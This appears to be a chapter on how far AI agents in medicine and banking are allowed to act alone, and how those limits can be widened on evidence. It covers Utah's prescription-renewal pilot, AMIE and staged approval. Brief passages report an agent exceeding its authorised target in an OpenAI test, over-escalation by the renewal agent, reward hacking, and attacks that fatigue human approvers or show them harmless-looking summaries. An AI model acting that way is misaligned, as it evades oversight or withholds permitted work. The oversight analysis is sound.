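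The difficulty is that no record shows what would have happened under the doses the program preferred. A common way to estimate this is to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ the doctors' behaviour, the weight of patient $i$ and the estimated value of the policy are

$$w_i = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

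If the policy always chooses one action in each state, a patient counts only if the doctors made the same choice in every period. If they agreed with the policy 70% of the time, they would agree in all 18 periods in $0.7^{18}$, or about 0.16%, of cases, which is roughly 129 of the 79,073 admissions. At 50% agreement, fewer than one patient would be left. Adding some randomness to the policy keeps more patients in the calculation, but a few of them may still determine the result. Multiplying probabilities across periods makes long treatment plans hard to evaluate, just as it makes long unsupervised runs unreliable.

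Gottesman and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn about this loss of usable data and about information missing from the records. If a doctor gives a high dose because a patient looks very ill, the patient dies, and the database does not record how the patient looked, the program may treat the dose as the cause of death. The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy is weak evidence for a similar reason, since doctors may depart from standard doses most often in the hardest cases.

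Later studies have made more progress with narrower questions. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a learned policy for insulin doses on 16 hospital patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but there was no comparison group, and hospital treatment often lowers blood sugar anyway. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when to add one drug, vasopressin, in septic shock. In the records of 10,217 patients not used in training, mortality was lower when doctors had acted as the rule advised. Far more patients' records match a rule about one drug than a policy covering 18 successive choices, but this evidence, too, comes from decisions doctors made on their own, so showing that such a policy saves lives would take a randomised trial.

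### AMIE: an agent that may ask but not advise

Google's AMIE is a language-model system that questions patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes a version that takes the patient's history but is barred from giving individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits these drafts, and the patient receives no diagnosis or treatment plan until the physician approves it.

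The study used 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients in text conversations. It compared the restricted AMIE with primary care physicians and with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. Other physicians supervised all three. In blinded ratings, AMIE took better histories, wrote better summaries and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either human group, and the decisions made after supervision were also better. Supervising AMIE took physicians less time than a whole consultation had taken in earlier work.

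The comparison probably makes the clinicians look worse than they are. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study did not reproduce normal practice, and few physicians are used to interviewing patients by text while withholding advice. The supervising physician also depended on the questions already asked. If AMIE never asks about recent travel, its summary will not show the physician that anything is missing.

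Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reported a test of AMIE with real patients in 2026. AMIE interviewed 100 adults by text in the days before an urgent-care appointment, while a human supervisor watched every conversation. The supervisors never had to stop one. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. The study had no comparison group, and with only 100 conversations, the true rate at which supervisors would need to step in could be as high as about 3%. The results support further use of AMIE with a physician making the decisions, but not a wider scope.

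### Utah's prescription renewals

The US state of Utah has gone further and plans to let an agent act before any physician has seen the case. Under a programme that suspends some state rules for approved companies, it signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025, and the pilot began in January 2026. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

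1. The patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks a national pharmacy database and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose.
3. The agent asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.

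The agent may not start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the agent's list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list. It also proposes questions about bleeding before every renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, followed by a physician's visit at about day 90. The original list therefore included riskier drugs than its description suggests. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

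The memorandum's main concern is that the agent lacks some relevant medical information. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not a new diagnosis of kidney disease or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. Such information matters most in chronic illness, which the pilot treats. The office still decided against requiring full medical records, because human clinicians also renew many prescriptions without them and about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records or offer a free remote appointment, and note why any patient declines both.

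### What the early results show

Physicians check every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy in the first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they come to roughly:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first physician agreed | 655 |
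| Renew | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed on the information available | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Escalation was too cautious | 87 |

If the physicians' views on escalation cover all the cases the agent did not renew, its escalation precision was 69%. Its recall was then about 90% if only the 22 doubtful renewals needed a person, and about 75% if the other 43 did too. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, and the sample was small, so the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also judged most cases from the information the agent had collected, so they would not have known about anything it failed to ask.

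The results contain little evidence about rare harm. If 250 renewals pass without a serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%. The original agreement would have let the agent renew prescriptions unaided after 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. The state now requires 250 renewals in each group of drugs, and its own approval, before that group moves to the next stage. This is a considerable improvement, because hundreds of safe renewals of allergy tablets are not evidence that the agent can safely renew blood thinners.

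After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited. Seven months into the pilot, a physician still had to approve every renewal.

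Under the signed agreement, physicians in the next phase would review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after the agent had issued it, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10%. If a fault affected 1% of 1,000 renewals, a full review would include about ten affected renewals, while a 10% sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could also "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it was too cautious. That would help patients who wait unnecessarily, but the system might also approve some cases that needed a physician. Utah considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

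### Who decides how far the Utah agents may go?

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address what happens once physicians no longer review decisions before they take effect. The two bodies have since set up a joint working group.

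Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped some claims at the greater of 200 dollars or six months of fees. The state's memorandum called for removing the malpractice clause and for an exemption from the cap. The state now forbids participating companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires insurance or self-insurance that covers the AI system's errors. Each prescription also carries the name of a licensed physician. This identifies who is accountable, but if the physician has not seen the case, it does not show that anyone exercised judgement.

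Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal law. Doctronic regards its agent as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but the FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The renewal agent may therefore soon act alone without the kind of trial that the retinopathy test had to pass.

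In September 2026, Utah also let the company Nolla Health begin a pilot of an AI agent that writes first prescriptions for acne. The agent can choose only among approved creams and similar treatments for adults, and must block or escalate severe cases and pregnant patients. The state's published rules require two physicians to approve each prescription at first. The agent can move to the next stage only if physicians agree with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of the conditions that should stop it. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a lighter first stage, in which one physician checks each prescription for 100 patients. The possible harm is a better guide to an agent's scope than whether the prescription is new, because a wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

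### ADVOCATE: an agent for heart failure

ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is funding an agent with a much wider scope through its ADVOCATE programme, announced in January 2026. The agent's intended tasks include arranging appointments, giving advice on diet, and writing and modifying prescriptions (American Hospital Association, 2026). Utah's renewal agent, by contrast, is not allowed to change doses.

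In September, ARPA-H chose three companies to develop competing agents for patients with heart failure. One of them, Updoc, separates conversation from the authority to act by requiring a rule system built by clinicians to validate each action before the agent carries it out. The rule system only enforces limits, so it could cap a dose but not choose the right one. Stanford University is building a second AI system to monitor the agents after release, using simple filters and rules first and then a slower, more thorough audit. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate the results.

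The companies must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts. When the programme began, the FDA had approved predictive AI but no generative systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, plans to run the agents first in "shadow mode", where they make recommendations without affecting care, and then in randomised trials. The trials would compare patients whom the agent helped to treat with similar patients whom it did not, a comparison that the AI Clinician lacked.

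### Did the evidence justify the scope?

The systems differ most in what their developers had to show before the software could act alone:

| System | Most consequential action without prior approval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller | Gives a dose | Randomised trials on patients |
| Retinopathy test | Sends a patient home for a year | Comparison with specialist grading, against targets fixed in advance |
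| Utah renewal agent | None in the first phase; later, renews a drug | Agreement with the company's physicians |
| Restricted AMIE | Chooses what to ask | Simulated consultations and a small study with patients |
| AI Clinician | None | Records of other doctors' decisions |

The evidence for the first two covers the same action that the software takes in practice. Utah's evidence is less direct, because a physician can agree with a renewal that later harms the patient. That evidence would be stronger if the state followed patients for several months and compared them with similar patients who renewed their drugs in the usual way. The evidence for AMIE and the AI Clinician does not justify letting either treat patients unsupervised, though AMIE's is enough to justify using it to prepare a physician's work.

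### What patients lose when an agent must wait

Delays in adjusting treatment can do serious harm. In heart failure, doctors usually start several drugs at low doses and raise them over time, and many patients never reach the full dose. The STRONG-HF trial (Mebazaa et al., 2022) compared usual care with a plan to reach full doses within two weeks of leaving hospital. Within 180 days, 15.2% of patients on the faster plan had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of those receiving usual care. The faster plan therefore prevented about one such event for every 12 patients.

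The trial is strong evidence for faster treatment but weaker evidence for an unsupervised agent, because patients on the faster plan had frequent visits, with examinations and blood tests, and clinicians decided whether each increase was safe. An agent would need the same information. Most of the delay in ordinary care comes from waiting for an appointment, and an agent could shorten that wait even if a clinician approved every change. If an agent looked after 1,000 patients and proposed one change for each every two weeks, approvals at five minutes each would take about eight hours per working day, or roughly one full-time clinician. That would be expensive, but would cost far less than 1,000 appointments every two weeks.

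The time between decisions therefore matters as much as their number. An insulin pump has to act within five minutes, so requiring approval would make it useless. A heart-failure dose can usually wait a day for approval from a clinician hundreds of miles away, which matters because nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

The harm caused by waiting is harder to estimate for prescription renewals. Utah's memorandum cites about 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that share includes people who cannot afford the drug. A faster renewal does not help them, or people who stop because of side effects. The number of deaths that a renewal agent could prevent is therefore unknown and probably much smaller than 125,000.

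Patients need not go without their medicine while a case the agent has escalated awaits review. Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. For most drugs on Doctronic's list, a physician could use that time to review the case. But if the drug itself may be causing harm, as when a patient on a blood thinner reports unusual bruising, a person has to respond the same day.

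## What restriction costs and how limits can be widened

Many firms already buy highly capable models that developers have trained with reinforcement learning, and let them take only a few steps before a person intervenes. A firm can therefore limit what a model does and still get some of the benefit of that training. But the limits may prevent the firm from using some of the ability it paid for, and they can make borrowers or patients wait longer.

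### Three ways to combine training and limits

A bank could give its hardship agent a model trained on long tasks and keep it under narrow limits. This makes sense only if long training also improves short stretches of work. It may, because an agent can't complete 200 steps unless it gets nearly every stretch of ten right, so rewarding the whole task also rewards accuracy within each stretch. On METR's curve with $\beta = 1$, raising the time horizon from 1 hour to 27 hours increases success on a ten-minute task from 86% to 99.4%. But models with longer horizons differ in many other ways, so the curve doesn't show that longer training tasks caused the gain. Long training also teaches some skills, such as keeping track of work over hundreds of steps, that are of little use to an agent that stops after ten.

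A model trained with wide freedom might also behave badly when software or an officer blocks its actions, but the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. CaMeL's restrictions reduced the performance of the two strongest models by less than the average. Neither result isolates the effect of the length of training tasks.

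A developer could test both points by training copies of one model on tasks of at most 10, 50 and 200 steps, with the same total computation, and then running every copy under the same ten-step limit. The KLong experiments don't settle the question, because they varied the time limit in training but tested the finished agents without an approver. A bank can at least check the second point on its own system by having the enforcement layer refuse valid actions in a few hundred practice cases and reviewing what the agent does next.

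The bank could instead choose a model trained only on short tasks, which has had less opportunity to learn multi-step reward hacking and may be enough for a job like extracting figures from payslips. The bank would probably have to train one itself to handle a whole hardship case, and few firms do that. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that 17 of 20 teams interviewed used closed models from outside developers and that only one used models trained by reinforcement learning for its own application. Teams avoided such training because a new version of the underlying model could force them to repeat it.

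The other 19 agents may also have benefited from reinforcement learning. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the skill of current agents to such training inside the companies that develop the models.

The bank's third option is to start with narrow limits and widen them as evidence accumulates. This requires more testing, but the bank doesn't have to guess in advance how much freedom the agent can handle.

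### How far agents run in practice

Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025, and 86 of the systems described were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said no more than about ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Interviewed teams set these limits because the problems were complex, the agent's plans varied from run to run, and long runs took too long. Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, but it works freely within each stage.

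The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and may have counted steps in different ways. METR's time horizons have also grown several times over since then, so newer surveys are worth comparing:

- Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) covers developers and other professionals.
- Notion (2026) reports a survey of AI engineers that it ran with another software company and an investor.
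- Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026) covers financial firms. A security vendor commissioned it, and another vendor, Cognetryx, gives the breakdown by autonomy.
- The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, relays its main figures from the Financial Times.

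| Survey | Respondents | How much freedom agents have |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 1,100 people, April 2026 | 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot |
| Notion | Engineers whose teams use agents | 10% read-only, 65% can write with a person involved, 25% fully autonomous |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 340 IT and security staff, early 2026 | 7% have a person in every decision, 55% limited autonomy, 33% conditional, 5% high |
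| Bank of England | About 100 UK firms that answered in full | 80% use agents, 2% give them high autonomy |

The surveys define autonomy differently, so the 2%, 5% and 25% aren't directly comparable. In all of them, most agents still work under some human control. The range of actions agents can take seems to have grown faster than their autonomy. According to Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), which covers the same survey as Notion, 89% of teams with agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Most teams still require a person's involvement, but that person now has to catch mistakes that change records.

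Commercial products often allow more freedom than these firms grant. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 products in their index could start work when an email arrived or a database changed, and finish it without human involvement. Only 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent.

Common practice is weak evidence that a limit is right. None of these figures measures how many errors the limits prevented or how much useful work they stopped.

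### The case against restriction

A restricted agent leaves work undone that a freer one could finish, so more borrowers fall further behind while they wait for an officer. The agent's error rate leaves out these losses because the agent took no action. A firm that counts only the agent's mistakes will therefore set its limits too tightly. Financial firms' gains from AI have so far been in efficiency, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026). Tight limits may be one reason those gains haven't been larger.

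Approval can also take a lot of effort and provide very little protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see too many requests stop paying attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that could exploit this by tiring reviewers or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Isolating an agent from other systems avoids the problem, but someone then has to configure access for each new capability.

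Finally, people can go around a restricted tool. Claude Code has a setting that turns off every permission request, though Anthropic considers using it unsafe in most situations. A bank officer whose official agent is too slow might paste a borrower's payslips into a personal chatbot account, where the bank has no refund cap, audit trail or approver. Customers may leave too. In Stack Overflow's survey, 55% of respondents in financial technology used agents daily, compared with 31% in banking. That gap suggests that a cautious bank will face competitors that use agents more, though it doesn't show that regulation drove anyone away. If enough work moves elsewhere, a strict rule could leave borrowers less protected than a looser one would.

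Much of this is right, but some parts are stronger than others. Short delays often matter little. Pan and colleagues found that 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and teams said such agents were still about ten times as fast as people. A three-day wait for an officer matters more. The way to deal with approvers' fatigue is to ask them about fewer actions and let software enforce the limits on the rest.

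The claim that agents could safely do more than firms allow rests mainly on evidence from programming. The longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* notes that the rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The longest runs later became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, so run length also depends on who is using the agent and for what. Software is also easier to check than law, which Reid and colleagues list among the areas where agents struggle most. Hardship decisions are closer to law in this respect.

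The risk that people will switch to unapproved tools is harder to address. A bank can block outside chatbots on its own computers, but not on an officer's phone, so it also has to make the approved agent useful enough that staff prefer it.

These costs argue for different limits on different actions. Let $r$ be the share of an agent's proposed actions that are wrong, $q$ the share of those that a reviewer catches, $H$ the harm from one wrong action, $D$ the harm from delay and $C$ the cost of a review. Approval is worth requiring when

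$$r\,q\,H > D + C$$

Suppose 1% of proposals are wrong and officers catch 40% of those. If a wrongful refusal does 50,000 dollars of harm on average, reviewing a refusal prevents 200 dollars of expected harm, which easily justifies half an hour of an officer's time. At the same rates, reviewing a 40-dollar refund prevents only 16 cents of expected harm.

### How to widen a limit on evidence

A bank can widen a limit in four stages, separately for each kind of action and each class of case. Osogami's rule would instead lengthen the whole run one step at a time.

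1. **Trial without effect.** The agent works on copies of live cases, while officers decide the real ones without seeing its proposals. The bank then compares the two. This exposes nobody to the agent's mistakes, but can't show how borrowers would respond to its letters.
2. **Supervised use.** The agent's actions take effect once an officer has approved them. The bank records every correction and tests the officers with some deliberately flawed proposals.
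3. **Sampling.** The agent acts immediately, and officers check a random share of cases soon afterwards. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also sampled the high-confidence ones at random. Without that random sample, nobody would discover the cases in which the system was confident and wrong.
4. **Autonomy for that class of case.** Officers check a smaller sample, and the caps in the enforcement layer stay in place.

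The bank has to decide how much evidence each move requires. If the agent fails in a share $p$ of cases, independently of one another, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record is still consistent with at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A record of 3,000 cases without a failure therefore supports the claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The bank would need about 4,750 cases to support the same claim if there were one failure, and about 6,300 if there were two.

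A bank must choose the number of test cases before it starts. If it restarts the count after every failure, an agent that fails in 0.15% of cases will eventually pass, after about 60,000 cases on average. At 1,000 cases a day, that would take about 60 working days, and the bank might then believe the agent is safer than it is.

The same clean record can support much weaker conclusions:

| Circumstances | What 3,000 clean cases support |
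|---|---|
| Cases are independent and reviewers notice every failure | A rate below 0.1% |
| Reviewers notice only 40% of failures | A rate below 0.25% |
| Only 1% of the cases involve self-employed borrowers | A rate below about 10% for those borrowers |
| The supplier has since replaced the model | No firm limit for the new model |

Small groups therefore need their own evidence. If only 100 self-employed borrowers apply each year, the bank would need 30 years to collect 3,000 of their cases, so it should keep an officer in charge of those cases.

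A change in the mix of cases can also make an agent's past record misleading. Suppose the agent fails in 0.05% of cases in which the borrower has a regular salary and 2% of cases in which the borrower has just lost a job. If the second group grows from 1% to 20% of cases in a recession, the overall failure rate rises from 0.07% to 0.44%, although the agent hasn't changed.

A model update is harder to assess because the bank may not know what changed. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break existing workflows, which led one team to keep older models running beside the new ones. In a Bank of England survey of UK financial firms, reported by 凤凰网, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

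After an update, the bank can avoid starting over by running both versions on the same 3,000 stored cases and having officers read only those in which the results differ. If 2% differ, the officers have 60 files to read, which takes 30 hours at half an hour each. But they will miss any mistake that both versions make. The stored cases also don't include the borrower's answer if the new model asks a different question, so the bank still needs a period of supervised use.

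### The driverless car's operating area

Road regulators already approve automated driving systems for limited conditions and widen those conditions later. A driverless car has an operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it may drive itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public use. For public use, the manufacturer must define the domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside it. This works like an enforcement layer because the limit doesn't depend on the driving software's decisions.

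Waymo, a sister company of Google, expanded in this way. In August 2023, California let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. In November 2025, the department extended Waymo's approved area to much of the San Francisco Bay Area and southern California, and the company began taking public passengers on freeways.

Regulators can also withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her along the road. About three weeks later, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. An agent's permission should likewise depend on its supplier reporting failures honestly, because otherwise the regulator or the bank will be judging an incomplete record.

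A system approved for an area can still behave badly in some situations within it. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times, in some cases after a software fix. Waymo then recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars. Similarly, a hardship agent could do well on a class of cases overall but repeatedly mishandle one situation within it.

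Clean records are also least informative about the worst events. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The calculation uses the same $3/n$ rule, with miles in place of cases. Less serious crashes provide evidence much sooner. A bank can likewise count warning signs of a wrongful refusal, such as payslips the agent never opened, without waiting for someone to lose a home.

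The comparison with cars is imperfect because a car's location is easy to check, while the class of a hardship case may depend on facts that the agent has extracted. If the agent may act alone only when income is regular, and it also decides whether income is regular, it can in effect set its own limits. The bank's software should instead check for regular income using salary payments in the account history.

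### Widening the hardship agent's limits

The scope levels of Safin and Balta suggest freeing pending entries before payments. A small refund is a reasonable exception. The bank may never recover the money, but software can check the fee and cap the total loss. The bank might proceed in this order:

| Action to free | Evidence needed first | What would restrict it again |
|---|---|---|
| Read the borrower's accounts, draft letters, enter pending schedules | Logs show that the agent opens only accounts relevant to the case | Unexplained queries about other customers |
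| Refund a recorded fee of up to 50 dollars, within a daily cap | A verified cap and 300 clean refunds | Any refund that bypasses the cap |
| Ask the borrower for up to three documents | Borrowers reply as often as they do to officers | A rise in cases that close as withdrawn |
| Put a three-month deferral into force for borrowers with regular salaries | 3,000 clean cases under supervision | Too many errors in the monthly sample |

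The agent should be free from the start to pass cases to staff, but refusals should stay with officers. At 100 refusals a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 25 wrongful refusals in a working year. Even with a much longer clean record, the bank would still be relying on officers' ability to recognise a wrongful refusal.

For deferrals, the bank can decide in advance how many errors would lead it to require approval again. Suppose officers check 1,000 random deferrals a month and the threshold is four errors. If the true error rate is 0.1% and officers notice every error, a false alarm will occur in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 1%, the check will detect the change within a month 99% of the time, but it would miss a rise to 0.3% in about two months out of three. The bank should also require approval again, without waiting for the sample, if the supplier replaces the model or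 the law changes.

Restoring a limit takes staff as well as software. If the agent grants 500 deferrals a day and an officer needs half an hour to review each one, the bank would need about 36 officers working seven hours a day to bring back review. It should therefore let the agent decide only as many cases without review as its remaining staff could take back.
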